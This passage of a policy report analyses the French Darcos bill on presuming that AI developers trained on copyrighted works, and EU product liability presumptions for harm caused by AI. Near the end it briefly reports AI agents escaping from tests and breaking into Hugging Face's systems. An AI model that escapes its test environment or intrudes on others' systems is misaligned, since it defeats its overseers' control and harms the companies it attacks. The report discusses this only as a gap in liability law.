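The Senate limited the presumption of use to civil cases on the Conseil d'État's advice. This answers the objection that it would undermine the presumption of innocence, which applies in criminal cases.

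The Conseil d'État took a broad view of what could count as a sign. Its examples include a model's answers, technical analyses, scientific articles, a developer's public admissions, and facts that came out in foreign lawsuits. A French author could therefore use documents that American authors had obtained through disclosure. A single sign can be enough, though that sign may consist of several facts.

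It also thought French courts could apply the rule wherever the developer trained its model, as long as the courts dealt only with harm suffered in France. The novelist would then avoid the problem that ended Getty's training claim in London.

The presumption would cover both a model's developer and companies that build applications on the model. A start-up that sells a translation app has no records of how another company trained the model inside it. Under ordinary French procedure, the start-up could bring the developer into the case and pass the liability on. This should work if the developer is an established company, but much less well if the start-up downloaded the model from a group that nobody can trace.

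People disagree about how far the bill would shift the burden of proof. Truth on the Market's *C’est Presumé*, published in April 2026, calls the bill a "shortcut" under which plaintiffs would no longer need to show that a developer used their works, and the developer would have to prove that it didn't. The Conseil d’Etat describes a smaller shift, in which neither side carries the burden absolutely and the judge weighs all the evidence and can order further investigation. The two descriptions might lead to the same result in most cases, because the evidence will point one way or the other. The difference matters when the judge has weighed all the evidence and still can't tell whether the work was used. The bill's wording, "unless proved otherwise", suggests that the developer would lose in that case.

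### A bill that keeps running out of time

The Senate passed the bill unanimously on 8 April 2026. On 2 June the National Assembly's cultural affairs committee approved it unchanged. Emmanuel Maurel, who steered it through the committee, opposed every amendment that came to a vote, partly because a changed text would have to go back to the Senate. He wanted the bill to become law before the 2027 presidential election interrupted parliament's work.

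The full Assembly has never voted on the bill, which has depended on days when a smaller political group controls the agenda. Those days end even if the deputies have not reached the last item. The deputies ran out of time in June, as Burnod (2026) reported in *Assemblée nationale*. The Socialists then put the bill on their agenda for 19 November.

By then the bill had attracted 110 amendments, a large number for a single article. *PPL Darcos / IA et droit d’auteur* (Burnod, 2026) reported on 17 November that it had slipped to seventh place on the list. The committee voted for a compromise amendment the next day (Burnod, *Assemblée nationale / PPL Darcos*, 2026), but this did not secure a debate. The far-right Rassemblement National filed further amendments, which *PPL Darcos* (Burnod, 2026) describes as an attempt to slow the bill, following similar efforts by the centrist EPR group. The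 day ended before the deputies reached the bill (Journal du Net, *La proposition de loi Darcos n'a pas pu être examinée*, 2026).

The compromise has no legal effect unless the Assembly votes for it. The Senate's text is still the only version that either chamber has passed.

### Proving that a work was not used

Opponents' most basic objection is that a developer can't prove it didn't use a work. Alexandre Rudoni, a lawyer at Hogan Lovells Cadwalader, argues in Journal du Net's *Présomption d'utilisation* (2026) that it is impossible to show that one work is absent from billions of parameters, and that the bill provides no method for doing so.

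Anyone checking for the book would search the training files, though, not the parameters. This is an ordinary computing task if the files still exist. Béatrice Piron, a deputy who supported the bill against most of her group, told the committee that a developer only needs to keep a register of its training data. Maurel similarly replied that companies in other industries have to know where their materials come from.

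These replies are persuasive for future models but much less so for older ones, because the bill would also apply to lawsuits already under way when it takes effect, unless a court has given a final judgment. An innocent developer that trained a model in 2022 and deleted its files would need them to defend itself. The EU's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to document where their data came from and how they selected it, but this documentation need not list every book.

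Prisca Thevenot, an EPR deputy, proposed a six-month delay so that developers could prepare. The committee rejected it after Maurel said the matter was too urgent. In six months, a developer could index the files it still has but couldn't recover those it has deleted. A fairer rule might apply the full presumption only to models trained after the law takes effect, and require developers of older models merely to produce whatever records they have.

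The records may also be false. Jean Bodart, whose small centrist group backed the bill with reservations, warned that a developer could give the judge incomplete or cleaned-up data without the judge being able to tell. But he thought this showed why the bill was useful, since authors face even greater obstacles without it. A digital fingerprint of the data, filed before training, would reveal later tampering. The bill doesn't require one, so a court would have to rely on its expert to notice gaps.

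The Conseil d'Etat suggested that a developer could ask for such an expert, who would examine its data under rules that protect trade secrets. Rudoni reasonably asks why a presumption is needed if an expert can settle the question, since the author can already request an expert herself.

But the expert won't always find anything. If the files exist, the presumption does little more than give the developer a reason to cooperate. If they don't, the expert can report only that there is nothing to examine, and one side still has to lose. The strength of Rudoni's objection therefore depends on how many innocent developers would have no files to examine. In the economic models, that number also determined whether silence is a sign of guilt.

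Another deputy, Philippe Latombe, tried to make the developer's task easier. His *Amendement N°4* proposed to state that the developer could rebut the presumption by any means, including technical, organisational and contractual evidence. A developer might produce a contract in which its supplier promised to exclude pirated books. The contract would be some evidence, but it would not prove that the supplier kept its promise.

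### How strong a sign must be

Many of the amendments would require authors to show more before the presumption applies. Thevenot's *Amendement N°AC15* (2026) would have required a set of consistent and serious signs instead of a single sign, on the grounds that the existing standard was so low it would invite unfounded claims. Maurel objected that this would make authors prove what the presumption was meant to establish, and the committee rejected the amendment. *Amendement N°2* (Thevenot, 2026) proposed the same wording to the full Assembly.

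Other deputies proposed different wording. Genetet and Midy (2026), in *Amendement N°45*, asked for a "precise, serious and consistent" sign, while Latombe asked for an unequivocal and consistent one. Their concern is reasonable, because supporters have claimed a lot for weak evidence. Maurel wrote that a model's ability to produce work "in the style of" an artist could trigger the presumption, and gave the example of the images imitating the Japanese film studio Ghibli that spread online in March 2025. But as Bodart told the committee, a model can pick up a style indirectly, without training on the works themselves.

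Some invented figures show the difference between weak and strong signs. Suppose one developer in five trained its model on the novelist's book. Half of those models can imitate her style, but so can 40 percent of the others, which learned it from her imitators. If a model can imitate her, the probability that it trained on the book rises only from 20 to 24 percent. Now suppose that a fifth of the models trained on the book will repeat a long passage from it, and only one in a thousand of the others will. If a model repeats the passage, the probability that it trained on the book rises from 20 to 98 percent.

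Requiring several signs doesn't solve this. Three independent signs as weak as the imitation of her style would raise the probability to only 33 percent, so a rule that counted signs could accept the weak claim and reject one from an author whose only evidence is a long quotation. A better rule would specify which kinds of sign are enough, accepting a long, distinctive passage alone but not a resemblance in style alone.

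Another drawback of Genetet and Midy's wording is that it closely follows article 1382 of the French Civil Code, which already lets judges infer a fact from serious, precise and consistent signs. An author who can meet that standard could often win without the presumption. The American rule for patented processes is a useful middle course, since it requires the patent holder to show a substantial likelihood that the process was used and a reasonable effort to find out.

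The novelist's two sentences would fall in between. A membership test might strengthen her claim, but these tests are too unreliable on a single book to do much more.

### Exempting transparent developers

Éric Bothorel (2026), another deputy from the EPR group, proposed in *Amendement N°AC9* that no court could apply the presumption to a developer that met the transparency duties in article 53 of the AI Act. He thought it disproportionate to demand more proof from companies that already complied with European law. Maurel answered that following the AI Act shouldn't exempt developers from a rule meant to make copyright enforceable, and the committee rejected the amendment.

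The weakness of Bothorel's proposal is that authors can learn little from the disclosures article 53 requires. Developers have to publish a summary of their training content, using the European Commission's template. For material collected from the web, they list the top 10 percent of domains by amount of content collected. Small companies list 5 percent or 1,000 domains, whichever is lower. A large developer that collected text from two million domains would name only 200,000 of them. Even if it complied fully, the novelist would not know whether it had copied a small site that hosted her book.

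Still, Bothorel's amendment and the European Parliament's resolution have the same structure. He would have lifted the presumption from developers that are transparent enough, and Parliament would impose it on those that aren't. What separates them is the amount of transparency they expect. A legislature could combine the two by exempting any developer that lets authors search a complete index of its training files. An innocent developer would then know in advance how to protect itself, and the novelist could get her answer in minutes. (The index would need some checking, for the reason Bodart gave.)

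*Amendement N°AC6* (Bothorel, 2026) shows how such a condition can backfire. An author would have had to prove all of several things, including that her work resembled training data that the developer had declared or that could be identified, and that the developer had no documents proving it had excluded her work. Counting missing documents against a developer is sensible, but a developer that declared almost nothing would have escaped the presumption, because the resemblance would have been impossible to prove. The committee rejected this amendment too.

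It also rejected Bothorel's *Amendement N°AC8* (2026), which would have reserved the presumption for authors who had opted out of text and data mining. That limit has some logic, because a developer may lawfully mine a book whose owner never objected. But the mining exception requires lawful access, so an author whose book was in a pirate library can have a good claim even if she never opted out. The amendment would have denied her the presumption in the kind of case where she most needs it.

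Bothorel would have preferred no presumption. *Amendement N°AC4* (Bothorel, 2026) proposed deleting the bill's only article, repeating the French bar council's arguments that European law already covers the subject and that the bill would create legal uncertainty. Maurel cited a sharp reply from Jean Castelain, a former head of the Paris bar, defending the Conseil d'État's opinion. In the debate, Bothorel suggested giving people access to algorithms instead, as the EU's law on online platforms does. That would help authors only against developers that have kept good records.

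### Speculative lawsuits

Rudoni predicts a French version of "copyright trolling", in which people sue mainly to extract settlements. All works in a genre resemble each other to some degree, so he thinks almost anyone could find a resemblance and make the developer prove that it didn't train on their work.

Maurel dismissed the warning about a flood of lawsuits, writing that authors are already suing and that litigation is expensive for people without the developers' resources. His answer is incomplete because an innocent developer may settle to avoid the cost of a defence, as businesses do under Proposition 65.

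How often that happens would depend heavily on the developer's records. If a court expert's examination costs €100,000, a developer may well pay an author who demands €20,000. But once the developer has built a searchable index of its data, checking another novel might cost only €500, and it would have little reason to pay. Innocent companies with poor records would be the easiest targets. French courts also award compensation for the harm done rather than American-style statutory damages, so a weak claim is worth less in France than in the United States.

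Paul Midy's *Amendement N° 96* (2026) would have allowed only individual rights holders to invoke the presumption and would have barred courts from ordering interim measures based on it. The second limit is better, because a court that suspended a model over one plausible sign could do a great deal of damage before anyone examined the evidence. Restricting the presumption to individual suits would probably be counterproductive, since it would prevent small authors from sharing costs and could replace one large case with hundreds of small ones.

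The bill's supporters want the threat of lawsuits to lead to licences, which Maurel expects developers to buy before anyone sues. Arthur Delaporte, a Socialist deputy, told the committee in June that the prospect of the law had already helped restart talks between developers and authors' societies. Virginie Duby-Muller, a conservative, said some technology companies had begun signing contracts to avoid litigation.

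These are politicians' accounts, and companies may have had other reasons to sign. Even if licensing clearly rose after the law passed, the reason would be uncertain. A developer might buy a licence because it had used the works, or because it hadn't used them but couldn't prove that.

### Whether models would leave France

Digital companies have warned that some models could disappear from the French market, but they gave no example, according to Boero (2026) in *Les Français privés de certaines IA ?*. Roger Chudeau of the Rassemblement National told the committee that endless lawsuits could put off investors and compared the bill to the Maginot Line, the French fortifications that Germany bypassed in 1940.

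Maurel, a supporter, recalled similar threats to leave when Europe considered making streaming services invest in local productions. Netflix stayed, and by his count it now has 15 million subscribers. Piron, also a supporter, made the same point about the EU's data protection law, saying global companies chose to follow it because they wanted access to the market.

The comparison is imperfect because a developer can't easily predict how many authors will sue it, while a streaming service can calculate what an investment quota will cost. Companies also do sometimes hold products back. In 2024, Meta kept its image-processing Llama models out of the European Union, blaming regulatory uncertainty.

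The presumption would apply wherever training took place, so a developer could avoid it only by no longer serving French customers. A large developer that earned €200 million a year in France and expected the law to cost it €30 million would have good reason to stay. A small foreign developer with €50,000 in French sales might leave rather than risk paying for a single expert. France would therefore be most likely to lose specialised and free models, rather than the well-known chatbots that most people there use. These losses would be easy to overlook because developers don't announce products they never release.

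### Mistral's alternative

Mistral, France's leading AI company, opposes the bill and would prefer to pay a tax. Le Fil IA's *IA et droit d'auteur* (2026) reports that Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, restated his opposition in November, citing technological sovereignty, competitiveness and defence. AFNUM, a trade body for the digital industry, argued for negotiating instead of litigating, but the talks the government launched in June 2025 had already failed. Mistral and AFNUM were still campaigning against the bill ten days before the November session, according to Satellifacts' *PPL Darcos / IA et droit d'auteur* (2026).

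Mistral has a direct interest in the outcome. The bill's text contains no exception for French companies, although several deputies assured the committee that it was aimed at large American and Chinese companies. Another deputy, Alexis Corbière, mentioned that the French publisher Nouveau Monde Éditions accuses Mistral of using more than 200 of its books.

With a levy, authors would be paid without having to prove that their work was used to train a model, so they would not need to hire an expert or find suspicious sentences in its output. France has long had a levy for private copying, which people pay when they buy a phone or a hard drive, whatever they store on it. If AI developers paid 1 percent of their French revenue, and that revenue was €500 million a year, the levy would raise €5 million a year. Divided equally among 100,000 authors, that would be €50 each.

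She would also get far less than the roughly $3,000 per work that Anthropic agreed to pay, and the levy might replace her right to refuse to let developers use her book. Developers that had licensed all their data would pay at the same rate as those that had licensed none, unless the law gave them a discount, which they would have to prove they deserved. A flat levy would also not discourage developers from using pirate libraries, because they would owe the same amount wherever they got the book.

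## Presumptions in European liability law for harm caused by AI

Someone injured by an AI system may be unable to prove what went wrong even if the company hides nothing. Suppose a 74-year-old man with diabetes wears an insulin pump controlled by AI software. One night his blood sugar drops dangerously low, and he falls and breaks his hip. He suspects that the software gave him too much insulin, but he may instead have entered his dinner twice, or injected an extra dose by hand and forgotten. He can't see what the software calculated, and the engineers who built it may not know why it chose a particular dose.

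He could sue in two ways. Under national rules on fault, he would have to prove that somebody was careless, that this led to the wrong dose, and that the dose injured him. Under product liability law, carelessness doesn't matter, but he would have to prove that the pump was defective and that the defect injured him. In September 2022 the European Commission proposed two directives, one to ease each kind of claim, but only the one on product liability became law.

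### The proposal on fault

The European Commission's *AI Liability Directive* (2022) would have let a court order a company to disclose evidence about a high-risk AI system, a category in the AI Act that includes many medical devices. The patient could have asked for such an order even before suing, if the company had refused his own request. He would have needed to present enough facts to make his claim plausible, and the court would have protected trade secrets and limited the order to what was necessary.

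If the company defied such an order during the lawsuit, the court would presume the breach of duty that the evidence was meant to prove. For example, if the patient obtained an order for the records of the software's training data and the company ignored it, the court would presume that the data fell short of the AI Act's quality rules. The company could rebut this presumption with evidence such as an independent audit from before the pump's release that found plenty of older patients in the data.

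Now suppose that the company obeys, and the records show that the training data included hardly anyone over 70, in breach of those rules. The patient still has to connect the breach to his overdose, which could mean explaining how the software works. The proposal therefore contained a separate presumption that the breach caused the AI system's output. It would have applied if:

1. the patient had proved the breach of a duty meant to protect against this kind of harm, or the court had presumed it
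2. the breach was reasonably likely to have influenced the dose
3. the patient had proved that the dose injured him

The company could have responded by retraining the software on balanced data and showing that the retrained version gave the same dose. A court could also have used both presumptions in one case, so if the company defied the disclosure order, the patient might have had to prove little more than that the dose injured him.

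Paperwork offences would not have met the second condition. The Commission gave the example of a company that failed to file certain documents or register with an authority, which couldn't reasonably have changed what the AI system did. The proposal also gave companies a reason to keep good records, because for a high-risk system the court would not presume causation if the company showed that the patient could reasonably get the evidence and expertise to prove it.

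The Commission stopped short of reversing the burden of proof because it thought the extra liability might discourage companies from developing and using AI. In its public consultation, businesses had warned against a complete reversal, while consumer groups and academics strongly supported compulsory insurance and liability regardless of fault. The Commission left those two measures for a review five years after the directive took effect.

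### Why the Commission withdrew it

The review never happened because the directive never passed. Parliament suspended work on it until the AI Act was finished. In February 2025, the Commission listed the directive among proposals to withdraw, citing "no foreseeable agreement" (Euronews, 2025). Jozef Síkela, a European commissioner, later attributed this to reluctance among national governments, according to Soares (2026) in *European Parliament Divided on How to Govern AI At Home and Abroad*.

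There were probably other reasons for the withdrawal. Stanciuc (2026), in *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*, describes it as part of a drive to simplify EU law and make Europe more competitive. The announcement also followed a Paris summit at which the American vice president, JD Vance, criticised European AI regulation. Verfassungsblog's *Anatomy of a Fall* (2025) says that American opposition may have had some influence, but that the proposal's prospects were already poor.

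Parliament was divided over the AI liability directive. Its internal market committee called the directive premature and unnecessary in May 2025, according to the European Parliament's *AI liability directive*, a history of the proposal. The Commission formally withdrew it that October. Two months later, the legal affairs committee voted against challenging the withdrawal in court, according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Parliament’s Legal Affairs Committee rejected proposal for legal action*.

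### The new product liability rules

The surviving law, *Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024), replaces a product liability directive from 1985. It treats software as a product, so an AI developer is liable as a manufacturer whether customers install its system or use it online. It doesn't cover free, open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity.

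The new rules apply to products that go on the market from 9 December 2026. (The original wording was "after 9 December", which the EU corrected in May 2026.) Older products stay under the 1985 rules, although a software update that substantially changes a product can bring it under the new ones.

Under Article 9, once the patient has made his claim plausible, the court must require the manufacturer to disclose the relevant evidence it has, but only what is necessary and proportionate. The manufacturer can ask for evidence too, such as the record of meals on the patient's phone. According to the directive's recitals, which set out its reasons, a manufacturer may have to create new documents by compiling what it already holds. This could help the patient a good deal, because a table of his doses that night is much more useful to him than a copy of the company's database.

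Article 10 leaves the patient with the burden of proving the defect, the injury and the link between them. It then provides several presumptions, all rebuttable.

A court must presume that the pump was defective if the manufacturer fails to disclose evidence as Article 9 requires. If the patient has a hospital blood test that shows too much insulin and the company refuses to hand over the pump's dose log, the company could still rebut the presumption by showing that the insulin cartridge holds as much as it should after a normal night, so the extra insulin must have come from somewhere else. But the duty to disclose covers only evidence "at the defendant's disposal", so it may not help the patient if the pump kept no log or the company deleted it a year ago. The withdrawn proposal would have let courts order companies to preserve evidence as well as disclose it. Under the new directive, the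 patient would have to rely on national rules about destroyed records.

The court must also presume a defect if the pump did not meet a mandatory safety requirement meant to protect against the kind of harm the patient suffered. According to the recitals, this includes a product that can't log its operation when the law requires it to, so the patient could use the missing log against the manufacturer. The manufacturer might respond with readings from a separate glucose monitor showing that his blood sugar had collapsed before the pump delivered anything. The AI Act will require high-risk systems to keep logs automatically, but lawmakers postponed its high-risk rules in 2026. For now, a claim about missing logs has to rest on another safety law.

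An obvious malfunction has the same effect. The recitals give the example of a glass bottle that explodes in ordinary use. If the pump emptied a week's supply of insulin into the patient while he slept, he wouldn't have to find out what had gone wrong inside it. The manufacturer might show that the patient had installed unofficial software that removed the dose limit. This might not be enough if many patients do the same, because the presumption covers any use the manufacturer could reasonably foresee.

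After establishing a defect, the patient must still show that it caused his injury. The court presumes that it did if the injury is of a kind typically consistent with the defect. Insulin overdoses often cause low blood sugar, and people with low blood sugar often fall, so he should have little trouble meeting this condition. The manufacturer could rebut the presumption with a brain scan showing that he fell because of a stroke.

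### When the case is too complex to prove

None of this helps the patient if the manufacturer discloses everything, the pump met every safety rule, and the dose was twice the usual amount but not absurd. The log might show a dose that no expert can explain. Under Article 10(4), a court must presume the defect, the causal link or both if the patient faces excessive difficulties in proving them, particularly because of technical complexity, and shows that they are at least likely.

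The claimant has to argue that proving the case is excessively difficult, but doesn't have to prove that difficulty or explain how the AI system works. Complexity alone isn't enough for a presumption, just as the opaque pay system in *Danfoss* wouldn't have been enough without a pay gap.

Suppose that two in every 10,000 users went to hospital with low blood sugar each month before a software update, and eight did afterwards. If nothing else changed, the update accounts for six of the eight cases, so there is a 75 percent chance that it caused the patient's overdose. That chance would probably be high enough to count as "likely". To rebut the presumption, the manufacturer could run the patient's readings from that night through the previous version of the software. If the old version recommends the same dose, the overdose was probably one of the two cases that would have happened anyway.

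How much this presumption helps depends on the country, because national courts apply their own standards of proof. The recitals note that these standards often require a high degree of probability. Where judges must be nearly certain, the patient would normally lose with a 75 percent probability, so the presumption could win him the case. Irish civil courts require only that a claim be more likely than not, so 75 percent would be enough without the presumption.

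The directive also doesn't specify how convincing a rebuttal has to be. The EU's stated aim was to avoid reversing the burden of proof. But national courts will have to decide who carries the burden of persuasion, and therefore loses, if the judge finds the manufacturer's test and the patient's statistics equally persuasive.

A manufacturer that fails to rebut the presumptions can still escape liability by proving that nobody could have discovered the defect, given the most advanced scientific knowledge available while it controlled the product. AI developers may well argue that nobody could have predicted what their system would do, but according to the recitals, a manufacturer should remain liable if it designs a product that can develop unexpected behaviour. Countries that already deny manufacturers this defence can continue to do so, which means that a manufacturer could be liable in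 one country but not in another for the same defect.

Member states have until 9 December 2026 to write the directive into national law. No court has applied the new presumptions yet, because they cover only products sold from that day on. If a country misses the deadline, an injured person there can't enforce the directive directly against a private company. They could ask the court to read existing national law in line with the directive as far as possible, or seek compensation from the state for the delay.

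### Harm that the directive does not cover

Only people can claim under the directive, and only for death, injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to property, or loss of data. It excludes property used only for work and data used even partly for work. The withdrawn proposal would have covered any kind of victim and any harm that national law compensates, as long as the harm came from an AI system's output and somebody was at fault.

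| What happened | Product liability directive | Withdrawn AI Liability Directive |
|---|---|---|
| An insulin pump injures a patient | Covered | Covered if somebody was at fault |
| A hiring tool rejects a woman because of her sex | Not covered | Possibly covered, but probably not if a manager made the final decision |
| An AI agent wrecks a company's servers | Not covered, because the victim is a company | Covered if somebody was at fault |
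| An investment chatbot loses a pensioner's savings | Not covered, because the loss is purely financial | Covered only where national law compensates such losses |
| A developer trains on a pirated novel | Not covered | Not covered, because the harm came from the copying and not from an output |
| A developer fails to report a dangerous model, and nobody is hurt | Not covered | Not covered |

Neither directive would therefore have helped the novelist. Liability law can also do little about breaches that harm no one, because there is nobody to bring a claim. That leaves those breaches to regulators such as the AI Office.

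The entry on hiring reflects a weakness in the Commission's proposal that was identified on Verfassungsblog. A recital excluded harm from a human decision when the AI system had only given advice. People often follow such advice with little scrutiny, so many companies could have avoided the proposed rules by having a manager sign the software's recommendation. Courts might have closed the gap by treating a decision as the software's if the software had largely shaped it.

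The proposal would also have covered companies that use AI systems, such as a hospital that ignored the pump's instructions. Under the product liability directive, the patient can sue the manufacturer and some businesses that import or sell the pump. He can sue the hospital only under national law, where neither European presumption applies.

### If neither side can explain the system

Critics of these rules argue that a presumption helps little if nobody understands the AI system. Disclosure gives the patient records that his expert can't interpret, a difficulty that Fernández Llorca and colleagues foresaw for robots and drones. If the court then presumes a defect, the manufacturer has to rebut it without understanding the system either. The manufacturer will lose if courts insist on an explanation, whether or not its pump was faulty, but if they accept general assurances about careful engineering,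 the patient will again have to prove the defect himself.

Claimants may also struggle to obtain a presumption. Verfassungsblog warns that having to make a claim plausible before seeing any evidence could overwhelm them, and that national courts may interpret vague terms such as "excessive difficulty" differently. Both objections concerned the withdrawn proposal, but the product liability directive has nearly the same wording.

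Supporters can reply that disclosure duties lead companies to create records. A company that expects to lose if it can't show what its pump did has a good reason to build a pump that stores every reading and dose. This is only partly true of Article 9, because a company can compile new documents from stored data but can't recover a reading that was never stored. The presumption about missing logging equipment gives companies a much stronger incentive to store data, but only if a law requires the equipment.

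In product liability cases, a log of what an AI system did is often all the court needs, even though it doesn't record why the system did it. If the log shows accurate readings followed by a double dose, the pump was unsafe whatever the reason. If it shows that the patient entered his dinner twice, the court must decide whether a safe pump should have queried the second entry, which a judge can do without knowing how neural networks work.

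The reason for an output matters more in a fault-based claim, because the patient has to connect a particular mistake by the company to that output. Even then, an experiment can sometimes replace an explanation. Replaying one night's readings through an older version of the pump's software might take an expert an afternoon. A chatbot may answer the same message differently each time, so the expert would have to repeat the conversation, perhaps a thousand times, and count how often the harmful answer appears. Finding out what a large model would have done with better training data could mean retraining it at a cost of millions. The critics' objection is therefore strongest for fault claims about large models, and quite weak for a device with a good log.

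Another solution is strict liability, which in its purest form would require the patient to prove only that the pump's dose injured him. A company would then also pay for accidents that no reasonable design could have prevented. In July 2025 the European Parliament published a study that found both directives insufficient for high-risk AI and recommended a dedicated strict liability system, according to Inside Privacy's *European Parliament Study Recommends Strict Liability Regime for High Risk AI Systems*. Most businesses that responded to the Commission's consultation considered strict liability disproportionate.

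### The split in October 2026

The withdrawn directive came up again on 22 October 2026, when the European Parliament debated how to govern AI internationally. The parties that support Commission President Ursula von der Leyen disagreed about whether to bring it back.

Alex Agius Saliba, a Maltese Socialist, called the withdrawal "a big mistake". Kim van Sparrentak, a Dutch Green, asked why a manufacturer is liable for an exploding phone charger while AI companies get away with harm. According to Stanciuc, van Sparrentak wants a liability law that also covers the testing and development of AI. Brando Benifei, an Italian Socialist who helped negotiate the AI Act, had argued shortly before that the Act's fines can punish a company without compensating the victims, who still have trouble proving fault and causation.

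On the other side, Arba Kokalari of the Swedish centre-right said the AI Act already gives Europe a full set of rules, parts of which are not yet in force. She thinks Europe has to lead in developing AI if it wants to shape the world's rules, and that its companies are falling behind American and Chinese ones. Síkela, speaking for the Commission, said the AI Act and the new product liability directive already address some of the issues. Jahangir (2026) reports in *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* that Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's technology chief, had also said repeatedly at a Dublin summit that the AI Act was enough to deal with autonomous agents.

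The disagreement doesn't follow party lines exactly. Axel Voss, a German from the same centre-right group as Kokalari, was in charge of the directive in Parliament. Agence Europe's *MEPs Axel Voss and Brando Benifei want European Commission to resurrect AI* reports that he and Benifei asked the Commission to revive it. In the October debate, Voss proposed international inspections of AI, with mandatory testing and liability requirements.

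The new directive already covers van Sparrentak's exploding charger, because the malfunction is obvious. It also covers an AI product that plainly goes wrong and injures its owner, so the charger is a poor example of what is missing. German Green Sergey Lagodinsky made a stronger case for another law when he replied to Kokalari by raising AI agents that escape from tests. Hugging Face couldn't use the product liability directive after OpenAI's agents broke into it, because it is a company, and it would receive none of the money from any AI Office fine. It would have to rely on ordinary national law, without a presumption.

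Kokalari's point about rules not yet in force has some merit, because a few years of judgments under the new directive would show which injured people still can't prove their claims. But the directive excludes discrimination, financial losses and damage to companies, so the judgments won't cover those harms.

Reviving the 2022 text unchanged would do little to help a company in Hugging Face's position either. Its disclosure orders applied only to high-risk systems, and a general-purpose model in a laboratory test may not qualify. Its presumption of causation required proof that the developer had breached a duty of care, and the AI Act's duties mostly begin when a model goes on the market. For a presumption to help the victims of an escape, a new proposal would have to create a duty that applies during testing and require developers to log what their agents do in tests.
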